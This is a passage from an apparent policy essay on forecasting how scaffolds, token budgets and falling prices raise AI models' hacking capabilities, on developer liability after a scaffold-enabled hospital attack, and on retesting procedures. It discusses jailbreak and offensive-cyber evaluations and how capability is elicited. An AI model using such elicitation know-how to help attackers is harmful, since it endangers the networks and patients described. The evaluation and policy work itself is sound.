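E[1 − (1 − p)^k], with p drawn from Beta(α, β)

For example, if α = 1 and β = 9, the average success rate is 10% and the formula simplifies to k / (9 + k). The forecast is 69% for 20 attempts and 99% for 1,000. Predictions for large k depend mainly on the hardest problems, so the researchers also use more of their samples on those.

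They checked their forecasts against 10,000 actual attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, math and *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Across the models and datasets, their forecasts were closer to the true rates than those of the other methods. The most common older method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of attempts, did badly and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

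This validates forecasts for the outer loop, in which a scaffold clears the memory and starts again, but not for the inner loop, because Kazdan and colleagues assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. They exclude methods in which a model repairs its code after seeing an error message, which is how most hacking agents work. They also couldn't measure success probabilities below 1 in 10,000, and a large developer may need to predict the results of far more attempts than they had.

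A tester could check forecasts for long attempts by ignoring all results above 5 million tokens, extending the curve from the rest to 50 million, and comparing the prediction with the actual result. This would give some idea of the size of the error, though it wouldn't prove that the next tenfold extension would also work.

### Why scaffolds and restricted data are harder to forecast

A token budget is a single number, so a tester can double it repeatedly while keeping everything else the same. Scaffolds can't be arranged on a scale like this. A developer who knows how much a text editor and a debugger each helped still can't predict from that how much a third tool will add. Starace also found that the same scaffold can have very different effects on different models.

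A developer can still use past gains as a guide, as in the example of the six earlier models, but has to decide which cases are comparable. A forecast based only on scaffolds that became famous will be too high, because nobody writes about the ones that did nothing. If the developer uses only comparisons between well-built commercial scaffolds, the forecast may be almost no gain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own method, since a new training recipe could raise the boundary without more computation. They would notice this only when too many new models exceeded the old boundary.

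Gains from restricted data are even harder to forecast than gains from scaffolds, for which a developer at least has published results. It usually has none for a model combined with a government's classified files, and it can't test that combination on a small scale. The best substitute may be to give the model comparable secrets the developer already has, such as a list of unpublished flaws in its own software, and measure how much they help.

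### When a forecaster should change an estimate

Whatever the method, new evidence will change a forecast. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change on average. If Fₛ is the estimate at date s and Fₜ is the estimate that the same person will hold at a later date t, then

Fₛ = Eₛ[Fₜ]

In other words, today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates the forecaster expects to hold later. This follows from a basic result in probability theory, the law of iterated expectations. If someone thinks a capability doubles every 8 months, but also thinks there is an even chance that next month's evidence will lower the estimate to 5 months and otherwise leave it at 8, the estimate should already be 6.5. (The forecaster has to choose one quantity and stick to it. Averaging the number of doublings per year instead gives about 6.2 months.)

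AISI provides a real series of estimates to compare with this rule. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Task length would grow about threefold in a year at the first rate and about sixfold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. These figures track new models with a fixed token limit and a simple scaffold, so they don't measure gains from elicitation, but forecasts of those gains need revising in the same way.

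A change from 8 months to 4.7 doesn't in itself break the rule, because surprising evidence should change an estimate. AISI would have made a mistake only if it had expected in November that its estimate would fall and hadn't lowered it then. AISI presents its curve as a description of past results and "not a future prediction", so the rule applies only to people who use the curve as a forecast.

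After the two new models, the institute wrote that it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. A forecaster in that position should revise the estimate before the question is settled. If there is a 40% chance that the doubling time is now 3 months and a 60% chance that it is still 4.7, the estimate should fall to about 4 months.

The institute had checked how much its February estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which shows that the estimate didn't depend on one unusual result. This range isn't a forecast, because it contains no information about models that didn't exist yet.

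Other measurements also suggest that progress has accelerated. The institute calculates that METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus found a doubling time for hacking of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. However, many of the same models probably appear in all three series, so the results may not be independent evidence.

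### What repeated errors show

A third underestimate came in December. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, to hold out "for a lot longer". Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. The head start from the set-up error may partly explain this.

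Three underestimates in a row look like bias. If a forecaster is equally likely to be too high or too low each time, and the errors are independent, the chance of three straight underestimates is 1 in 8. That is too common to prove anything, but it should still change our minds somewhat. Suppose we initially thought there was a 20% chance that the forecaster was biased and would underestimate progress 80% of the time. After three underestimates, Bayes' rule raises that to

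(0.2 × 0.8³) / (0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.5³) ≈ 51%

The true figure should be lower, because the errors weren't independent. A single cause, such as better reinforcement learning across the industry, could have produced all three. People also remember failed forecasts more than accurate ones. If the three errors count as one independent piece of evidence, the probability of bias rises from 20% to just 29%.

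An unbiased forecaster can also be wrong in the same direction most of the time. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that someone publishes a scaffold that adds 20 hacking tasks to a model's score, and that otherwise the score stays the same. The average gain is one task per month. A forecast of one task will be slightly too high in 19 months out of 20 and far too low in the other. Gains from elicitation probably follow a similar pattern, with many useless ideas and a few excellent ones. If so, a forecaster who predicts the average gain should usually be a little too high, and a series of underestimates would be more worrying than the simple calculation suggests.

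The sensible response to three underestimates is therefore to shorten the estimate somewhat and keep a record of future estimates. Ten underestimates in a row, with different causes, would be much harder to explain without bias.

### Do abrupt jumps defeat forecasting?

All these methods assume that past trends will continue smoothly, which critics doubt. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists unpredictability among the factors that make every kind of AI risk worse, because capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect". The hacking tests provide some support for this view. AISI describes the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as some of the largest jumps in hacking capability it has observed. The sudden success on Zero Energy was another jump, on a network that AISI had given stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol's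 results on that network were all zeros, so a forecaster who had only those results would have had no upward trend to extend.

One reply is that some jumps are artefacts of scoring. If a test gives credit only for completing a whole task, a steady improvement in the separate steps can look like a sudden leap. Suppose an attack has 32 equally difficult steps and ends at the first failure:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average number of steps completed |
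|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

A record of only complete attacks would show almost nothing in the first two rows and then a rapid rise, while a count of steps would show steady progress and could have given a warning. The institute counts steps on "The Last Ones", and Jones and colleagues' elicitation probabilities also show changes that would not appear in a count of successes. Whether Zero Energy was a real jump depends partly on how far GPT-5.6 Sol got before it failed.

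The scoring argument shows that a steep rise in harm can be predictable if evaluators measure the right thing beforehand, but it doesn't make the danger gradual. A company whose network survives 31 steps and falls at the 32nd has still lost its data, so the steep middle column is the one that matters to victims.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem only partly to measurement. They list emergent abilities, along with noisy metrics and differences in training, among the reasons that simple trends often fail in practice. Supplying a missing tool can also cause a real jump. If an attack requires a debugger and the model doesn't have one, its chance of completing that step may be close to zero however much it improves at the other 31 steps. When someone supplies the debugger, the whole attack may suddenly become possible, and a record of partial scores would have given little warning. Forecasters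 have little evidence about gains of this kind except how often similar ones have happened before.

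## Who is liable for a capability discovered after release?

When a developer fails to forecast a capability gain and someone gets hurt, a court may have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen it. Suppose a company releases a model in January 2027. Its testers used good scaffolds and large token budgets, and the model never broke into a realistic network. In October, a stranger writes a scaffold that lets the model break into one and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient dies because the surgeons have to postpone her operation. Nobody can find the stranger, so the patient's family sues the developer.

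In the United States, the family would probably sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The death makes the claim easier to bring, because negligence law compensates purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. A judge might dismiss a claim for lost business without considering what the developer could have foreseen.

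### Duty, breach and proximate cause

A negligence claim has five elements: duty, breach, factual causation, proximate causation and injury. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that US state courts consider foreseeability when deciding three of them.

*Duty* concerns whether the developer owed the patient any care. A judge decides this, often before a trial. In the 1928 case *Palsgraf*, a railroad guard accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring a woman some distance away. The majority held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen harm to a person standing there. The dissenting judge thought that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else, and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, under proximate cause. State courts still disagree. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the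 question of duty. Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there are strong policy reasons against it, and New York looks closely at the facts of each case.

*Breach* concerns whether the developer took reasonable care, which is usually for a jury to decide. The jury weighs the likelihood and severity of the foreseeable harm against the available precautions. In a 1947 opinion, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

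B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the loss and P is the probability of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose that watching public forums for dangerous scaffolds costs $300,000 a year and lowers the chance of a $50 million disaster by two percentage points. It saves $1 million on average, so a careful developer would do it.

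The developer can be in breach without foreseeing the exact injury. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they took the same risk.

*Proximate cause* requires a close enough connection between the carelessness and the injury. Courts ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. An unexpected chain of events can defeat a claim, and the stranger's crime might count as one. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts now tend to treat misuse by a third party as an "intervening cause", which ends the defendant's liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it.

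The family also has to prove factual causation, meaning that the patient would have lived if the developer had been careful. If the scaffold worked equally well with a competitor's model, the developer could argue that the stranger would have used that one. Some victims will never bring a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

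### "Misuse in a cyberattack" or "this attack by this scaffold"?

Foreseeability, like surprise, depends on how broadly someone describes the event, so the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the attack was foreseeable.

| Description of the event | Could a careful developer have foreseen it in January? |
|---|---|
| Someone misuses the model in a cyberattack | Yes, since leading developers test for this |
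| Someone writes a scaffold that lets the model break into a hospital | Probably, though not when or how |
| This scaffold exploits this flaw in October and delays this operation | No |

Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable". They think courts may sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair.

Courts have sometimes used very broad descriptions when deciding whether an injury was foreseeable. In one case that Abungu cites, a collision sent a railroad engine around a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. In another, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed. Nobody could have predicted either sequence of events, but the courts held that both injuries were foreseeable. By that standard, the attack on the hospital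 was foreseeable too. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that experts have warned of serious misuse and many AI companies acknowledge the danger, which makes it harder for a developer to claim it did not know of the risk. But they also note that some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would harm society.

A good reason to judge breach by the broad description is that it counts many small risks together. Suppose there are 1,000 possible scaffolds like the stranger's, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $50 million disaster. Each adds only $5,000 of expected loss, too little to justify an expensive precaution against it alone, but together they add $5 million. A precaution that stops a fifth of them saves $1 million on average, even though the developer can't name any of them in advance.

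Even if the risk is described broadly, as "someone may misuse this model in a cyberattack", the family still has to identify something the developer should have done differently. The developer tested for that risk in January, and better tests might not have revealed what the model could do with a scaffold that nobody would write until October. The family would have to argue for some other precaution, such as a larger safety margin or closer monitoring.

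### Should courts make it easier for victims to sue?

According to Abungu, the legal scholars Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch think it should be enough that the category of harm was foreseeable. On proximate cause, Weil would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if it could not have anticipated the specific harm. Herbosch thinks liability is possible as long as a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, and that negligence law needs only targeted refinements to deal with AI. On either view, the family's claim wouldn't fail just because the stranger's scaffold was new, but the family would still have to prove breach.

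Abungu wants to change the law at the duty stage, so that judges recognize a duty whenever the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent injures someone and the victim sues the agent's developer. Abungu, following other scholars, bases this on *abstraction choices*, the decisions engineers always make about which questions to leave out when they define a problem. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, doesn't consider where the water comes from. AI developers choose large neural networks for their performance and give up much of the ability to explain or predict what the system will do. Abungu argues that because developers chose this unpredictability, they shouldn't be able to escape liability by pointing to it.

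This would matter most in states like New York, where the developer could argue at the outset that no reasonable company would have anticipated this scaffold. If the judge agreed, no jury would hear the case. Abungu reports that Kentucky's courts moved away from this detailed inquiry mainly because judges had been dismissing too many claims. Under Abungu's rule, the family would get past the duty stage, and the developer could still argue to a jury that it had been careful.

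The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the question of duty. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm won't make anyone more careful, because people can't guard against what they can't anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still count at the later stages, and that the rule might encourage general precautions such as more transparent designs.

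The argument from design choices fits the hospital attack less well than Abungu's own example, in which a scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery and the system's unpredictability causes the death. In the hospital attack, the model did what its user wanted, and the surprise came from the user's ingenuity. A perfectly transparent model might have been just as useful to him. Abungu's rule also may not apply, since it covers agents that the defendant developed. If the company released a chatbot and the stranger's scaffold turned it into an agent, the court would have to decide which of them developed the agent.

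### The foreseeability paradox

Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* bases a similar conclusion on who has the relevant knowledge. Ordinary people can't predict what an AI system will do, partly because they expect something that talks like a person to behave like one. Its creators could learn much more by testing it, but they currently have little incentive to. Rane adds that creators at least "know to expect the unexpected", which weakens any claim that they were surprised.

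Rane therefore suggests that courts begin with two presumptions: that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously harm someone. Developers could rebut these with evidence, such as published studies of how the model behaves and tests by independent experts. To judge whether a harm was foreseeable, a court would ask questions such as these:

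- Did the developer test for problems that researchers already knew about?
- Did the tests cover a representative sample of real uses?
- Did anyone suppress unfavorable results?
- Who provided the test data, and can outsiders examine it?
- Could a person override the system?

The developer in the hospital case might do well on most of these. The question about real uses is harder, because tests that were representative in January may no longer be so by October. Rane would require a new review whenever someone wants to put a tested model to a different use. Her example is a tool designed to help with bail decisions and later sold for sentencing. A review could work there because a company was openly selling the tool for a new purpose. But a criminal won't apply for a review, so the developer would have to notice that people were using its model in a new way.

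Rane is also too bleak about the industry when she writes that the creators of the main closed systems don't publish any analyses of how their models could go wrong. OpenAI publishes model cards, and Anthropic publishes risk reports. Her point about unequal knowledge still holds, since outsiders can check only some of what those documents contain.

### The best case for the developer

Once a scaffold has shut down a hospital, the danger looks obvious, but in January that scaffold was one of countless things a stranger might build. Suppose people publish 10,000 scaffolds that year and only one makes the model dangerous. The jury will hear a great deal about that one and almost nothing about the rest. Abungu notes that courts try to avoid hindsight bias by considering only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, but this is hard for a jury to do. A rule that accepts broad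 categories of harm may make the problem worse, because almost any disaster fits some category that the developer listed in a safety document.

The developer can also argue that its model was harmless until someone else changed what it could do. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient gets a wrong diagnosis, the university may be liable, but he doubts any court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. People can use and modify a general-purpose model in so many ways that its developer can hardly foresee them all or insure against them. For a similar reason, courts have been reluctant to hold the manufacturer of a non-defective component liable when another company builds it into a defective product.

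Despite this, Ramakrishnan thinks it is indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse. He defends negligence, with qualifications, because it is flexible and lets courts consider a model's benefits to people other than its developer and users. If a model teaches programming so well that one student becomes a thief, he thinks the developer shouldn't have to pay merely for having released it. Under negligence, the family in the hospital case would have to show what reasonable care required. He leaves open exactly how far a developer's duty to prevent misuse should extend.

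Ramakrishnan would, however, add a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could find the developer careless without any other evidence of carelessness. One possible definition of a malfunction is behavior that would be a crime if a person did it, which would include breaking into a hospital's network. In ordinary language, though, a model that obeys a criminal hasn't malfunctioned, particularly if he first removed its safeguards. The stranger's attack is a difficult case for the doctrine, which seems better suited to a chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide.

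### Public weights and early warnings

The hypothetical has so far left out whether the weights were public and whether the developer had any warning, two facts that could decide the case. Suppose in August a security researcher sent the developer an early version of the scaffold, with a recording of it breaking into a test network.

| Weights | Warning in August? | What the developer could still have done |
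|---|---|---|
| Closed | Yes | Retest the model, block this use and suspend accounts |
| Closed | No | Monitor accounts and public forums for signs of danger |
| Public | Yes | Warn hospitals and software makers |
| Public | No | Very little, since people already had their own copies |

The family's case is strongest if the weights were closed and the developer ignored the warning. By August, the scaffold was foreseeable even under the narrowest description, because the company had a copy. The developer can't argue that it seems foreseeable only in hindsight, and nearly all the scholars' disagreements become irrelevant. The developer could still argue that the warning was one of thousands and looked no more credible than the rest.

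Without a warning, the family would have to show that the developer should have known. Negligence law allows this argument, so a company can't protect itself completely by refusing to look. But it is much easier to prove that a company ignored an email than that it failed to search. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that pays people to report dangerous scaffolds is also collecting evidence for the people who may sue it. He concludes that tort law isn't enough without regulation that makes developers investigate.

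If the weights were public, the developer made its last effective decision in January. Ramakrishnan writes that publishing weights irreversibly gives the world whatever capabilities people can draw out of them, and that the best ways to do so may become evident only after release. The developer could quote him to argue that nobody knew about this scaffold in January. The family could quote him to argue that everyone knew new scaffolds would appear, so a careful company would have left a larger margin before doing something it couldn't undo. The family has the better argument if the January tests showed that the model was close to being dangerous, and the developer does if the model fell far short.

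A warning in December, before the release, would greatly strengthen the family's case about public weights, while one in August adds little except perhaps a claim that the company should have alerted hospitals. A jury should also consider the benefits of publishing weights, such as letting independent researchers study how a model works.

The rules that Weil, Herbosch and Abungu propose would help the family equally in all four versions, because they concern duty and proximate cause or the general category of harm, and the versions differ almost entirely on breach.

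### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, the family could sue without proving carelessness. The revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The family would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death, but courts can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.

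A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is a reasonable-expectation standard too, but it concerns what the public may expect of the product instead of what the developer expected to happen. Article 7 lists circumstances that courts must consider, including:

- the effect of any ability to continue learning or acquire new features after the product goes on the market
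- the reasonably foreseeable use of the product
- the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it
- the time when the product went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it, the time when it left that control

The provision on new features doesn't contain the word "foreseeable". The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm this causes. This resembles Abungu's argument about design choices. But a model with fixed weights doesn't learn after its release, and a court might regard the stranger's scaffold as another product used with the model. The scaffold's effect would then have to be reasonably foreseeable.

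The stranger's criminal purpose also makes liability harder to establish. The preamble counts some misuse as foreseeable use, but its examples are an operator who loses concentration and the behavior of children. A court might decide that a model, like a kitchen knife, isn't defective just because a criminal can use it.

If the family proves a defect, the developer has two relevant defenses. The first is that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. The developer loses this defense if the defect results from something within its control, such as a software update, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. This exception is important for closed models because a company that runs the model on its own computers can change it at any time, so it can't simply say that the model was safe in January.

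The second defense is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. The exception for updates doesn't apply to this defense. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone at the time, regardless of what the company knew. If the scaffold was on a well-known public forum in August and the company still controlled the model, the defense would probably fail even if nobody at the company had read the post. Member states may keep or introduce rules that withhold this defense, within limits.

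For public weights, the defense depends on whether the danger was discoverable in January. Someone could have written the scaffold then, since it was only ordinary code. The directive doesn't settle whether that is enough to make the danger discoverable. If it is, the defense will hardly ever succeed when the danger comes from a scaffold. If the defense requires only that no known method would have led a skilled tester to the danger, the developer in the example has a good chance.

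Control is also harder to judge when the weights are public. The directive treats the ability to supply updates as a form of control, and a developer can always publish a safer version. But the preamble excuses a manufacturer when the owner doesn't install an update, and the stranger wouldn't install one. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts will have to decide whether this exemption covers a company that gives away weights partly to attract customers.

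### Strict liability and the model bills

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for the harm it causes, even if it was careful. US courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous and usually decline to apply strict liability once a dangerous object has left its maker's control. A general strict liability rule for AI would probably need legislation.

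The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that the institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published in July for legislatures to adopt. The bill would make the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted unexpectedly.

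One death is far below the threshold, but shutting down a hospital might count as disrupting critical infrastructure. If it did, and the weights were closed, the family would only have to show that the model caused the harm. The January tests wouldn't protect the developer, and it wouldn't matter how anyone described the scaffold or whether the company had received a warning.

For public weights, the developer would be strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any later use or derivative model for five years after release, which in the example means until January 2032. Insurers would know how long they are exposed, although people could keep using the weights after that. But the foreseeability condition reopens the argument about how to describe the attack. Taken literally, the summary could even give a developer a better defense if it published the weights than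 if it kept them closed, although publishing them gave it less control.

The high threshold answers part of Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability, because the developer of the programming tutor wouldn't have to pay for one student's theft. But the threshold doesn't solve the problem of very large disasters. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a company can't pay more than it has, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than the company is worth.

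A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would cover smaller harms by classifying frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Victims would still have to prove a defect. Courts would consider, among other factors, whether the developer monitored the model after release and retested it after its capabilities materially improved or its deployment changed.

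The developer could escape liability by proving that somebody else's "substantial alteration" caused the harm. The alteration must change the model's capabilities, behavior or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen "at the time of release or last update". Routine fine-tuning and prompt engineering don't count, and neither does any modification the developer should have known its release would make possible. Since the developer has to prove all this, it would probably lose if a judge described the stranger's work as "adding a scaffold", but it might win if the judge looked at the particular scaffold and found it novel.

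This bill specifies a reference date, which moves when the company updates the model. If the company updates the model in September, after the researcher's warning in August, a court would judge the scaffold by what the company could foresee in September, and the defense would fail. Without an update, the date remains January. The clause could therefore discourage a developer from issuing an update that would make the model safer. The bill partly corrects for this by letting a court treat poor monitoring and slow repairs as evidence of a defect, so a company that ignored the warning to keep its January date would give the family another argument.

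## How should expectations be revised after release?

A developer that predicted in January what people would do with its model needs a way to change the prediction in June without losing the original. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether it was careless in January or slow to react in June. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. State what a particular actor, with a particular budget, could get from the model over a particular period.
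2. Leave a margin below the danger threshold for what the tests missed and for later gains.
3. Decide in advance which events will lead to another test.
4. Test the old model again with new methods.
5. Decide what to do about the result.

Some laws and company policies already require parts of this, but they leave most of the numbers blank.

### Writing down an expectation

Goemans and colleagues observe that the absolute ceiling of a model's capabilities is becoming harder to find, because finding it takes a lot of computing and many experiments with scaffolds. They report that developers increasingly ask a narrower question: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" An answer specifies r and t in C(m, r, t), so later events can prove it wrong.

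For the model tested on 100 hacking tasks, a developer might write down these invented forecasts on release day:

| Actor | Budget | Period | Tasks the actor could complete (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone criminal with public scaffolds | $500 | 6 months | 18 to 30 |
| A lone criminal with public scaffolds | $500 | 12 months | 20 to 40 |
| A criminal group with its own programmers | $100,000 | 12 months | 30 to 60 |

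If the danger threshold is 45 tasks, the lone criminal probably stays below it for a year, but the group may not. A single forecast of "about 40 tasks" would not have shown this difference.

A developer could set the two ends of such a range with a method from Pimpale and colleagues' *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). The paper bases its low forecast on results with its own simple scaffold, and its high forecast also uses the best results on public leaderboards. The high forecast is closer to what the public achieves. However, almost every leaderboard result came from a different scaffold, so it is hard to tell how much of the trend is due to better models.

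Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into raising a model's score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, aims for about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make. It says there will always be some way to improve the score, so there is no obvious place to stop. Exceeding any attacker's effort would be the cautious choice, but the paper says this is probably a poor use of effort and leaves the right amount as an open question.

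Specifying an attacker makes the stopping point less arbitrary, but it also lets the developer get a reassuring answer by assuming a weak one. Outsiders therefore need to see the description of the attacker as well as the result. The description also goes out of date as public scaffolds improve.

### How large should the margin be?

The margin has to last until the developer can do something about a gain. If a company tests every six months and needs another month to respond, a scaffold that appears the day after a test can do harm for seven months. A rough rule is:

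allowance for later gains = expected gain per month × (months between tests + months needed to respond)

If people learn to complete two more tasks each month, the allowance is 14 tasks. Testing every month would reduce it to 4. The separate allowance for under-elicitation is added to this.

The rule assumes steady gains. If they come in rare, large jumps, the developer should use a high estimate, such as the 95th percentile, instead of the average.

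*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a simpler margin, especially for models with public weights. It suggests setting thresholds well below the level of a human expert, for example halfway, and says the margin should allow for cheaper computing, wider access and growing expertise between calibrations. A halfway threshold is easy to apply, but it leaves unclear how long the margin will last. Half the distance could be five years of progress on a test where scores rise slowly, but a few months on hacking tests.

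Large margins make developers hold back useful models that would have been safe. But a developer that runs out of margin may still be able to release the model with extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, after tests failed to rule out that their models could help novices develop biological weapons.

### A worked example with token prices

AISI's two estimates of the best models' time horizon for hacking, 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million, show how quickly a margin can disappear. If a power law connects the two points, its exponent is

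ln(14/2) / ln(50/2.5) ≈ 0.65

and the time horizon H, in hours, for a budget of T million tokens is

H(T) = 2 × (T/2.5)^0.65

Suppose a developer decides that an 8-hour horizon is dangerous. In a test at 2.5 million tokens, H is a quarter of that, but it reaches 8 hours at about 21 million tokens, only 8.4 times the tested budget. If the token price halved three times, the same money would buy 8 times as many tokens, almost enough to reach the 8-hour horizon.

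Now suppose a criminal has $5,000 to spend on 1,000 targets, or $5 each, and tokens cost $1 per million on release day. As prices fall, the same $5 buys more:

| Price per million tokens | Tokens per target | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 5 million | 3.1 hours |
| $0.50 | 10 million | 4.9 hours |
| $0.25 | 20 million | 7.7 hours |
| $0.125 | 40 million | 12.1 hours |

The criminal reaches the threshold after prices halve about 2.1 times (log₂(21/5)). This takes about 25 months if prices halve every 12 months, and just over a year if they halve every six months. Under the slower schedule, a single unexpected halving, perhaps because a rival cuts its prices, would bring the date forward by a year, to month 13. A scaffold that did the same work with half the tokens would have the same effect.

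This is an illustration, not a forecast. The threshold, the criminal and the prices are invented, and the 14-hour estimate is longer than AISI's longest task. If the true figure at 50 million tokens were 10 hours, the threshold would move to about 33 million tokens. The curve is also drawn through only two points, so its perfect fit doesn't show that its shape is right. If the horizon stayed below 8 hours until 30 million tokens, the criminal would need about six more months under the slower schedule.

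The two figures describe the best models as a group, but individual models differ. For one recent model, AISI found a horizon of around 40 minutes at the smaller budget and 4 hours at the larger. By the same calculation, that model would reach an 8-hour horizon at about 160 million tokens, far outside the tested range.

Other assumptions make the example too reassuring. AISI's horizons are for 80% reliability, while a criminal with 1,000 targets might accept 10%. Real attempts can also cost much less than in the example, where the prices are invented. AISI's 50-million-token attempts cost about $10 on average, and at that price an attacker could have passed the threshold on release day.

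### What should prompt another test?

Each of the obvious triggers for a new test misses something:

| Trigger | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed interval, such as three months | Small improvements that add up | A sudden gain between tests |
| A new technique in a paper or code repository | Public scaffolds and training methods | Methods that attackers keep to themselves |
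| A jump on a public benchmark | Gains that others have already measured | Dangerous skills that no public benchmark covers |
| A large fall in token prices | Attacks that were too expensive before | Gains from better methods at the same price |
| An incident | Uses that no tester thought of | Anything that hasn't yet done harm |

Stelling and colleagues criticize a framework in which a company reassesses later versions of a model only if they show meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. They argue that by the time anyone notices a jump in capability, it may be larger than the safeguards can handle, and they recommend testing at frequent, regular intervals instead. A fixed interval is therefore the best basic trigger for reassessment, with other triggers used as reasons to test sooner.

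Goemans and colleagues suggest watching for public signals on agent leaderboards such as GAIA, SWE-bench and Cybench, and on GitHub, Reddit and X. A developer could promise to retest its model whenever someone else scores ten points higher with it than the developer did. That rule would have triggered a retest when Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on real programming problems nearly doubled. But Pimpale and colleagues note that the best leaderboard scaffolds often include prior knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and writing test cases. So a jump like this is a good reason to test the model on dangerous tasks, but it is weak evidence of how the model will perform on them.

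Triggers also need a suitable threshold. In the worked example, each halving of the token price lengthens the tasks within reach by 57%, so a halving justifies a new calculation but a 5% discount doesn't. Staff will learn to ignore triggers that are too sensitive, a problem that O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe as alert fatigue in *Deployment corrections*. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for documenting tests, calls for a written record of the triggers and the process that follows when one occurs. Without a written process, a company can review a new scaffold as promised but take no further action.

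### Testing old models with new methods

To measure what a new scaffold adds, testers should run the old weights in both the new scaffold and the original one, with the same tasks, token budget and scoring. Starace similarly held tasks and conditions fixed. If the score in the original scaffold has risen too, something other than the scaffold has changed. Perhaps the developer updated the model under the same name.

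Testers rarely have to redo a whole evaluation after an update. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update requires them to revisit only the parts whose conditions it changes. If a new scaffold appears, testers can reuse the task definitions, scoring rules and estimates of how long the tasks take a person, but they need new evidence about what the model can do. If token prices fall, they may not need to run any new tests, because they can read the answer further along a capability curve they have already drawn.

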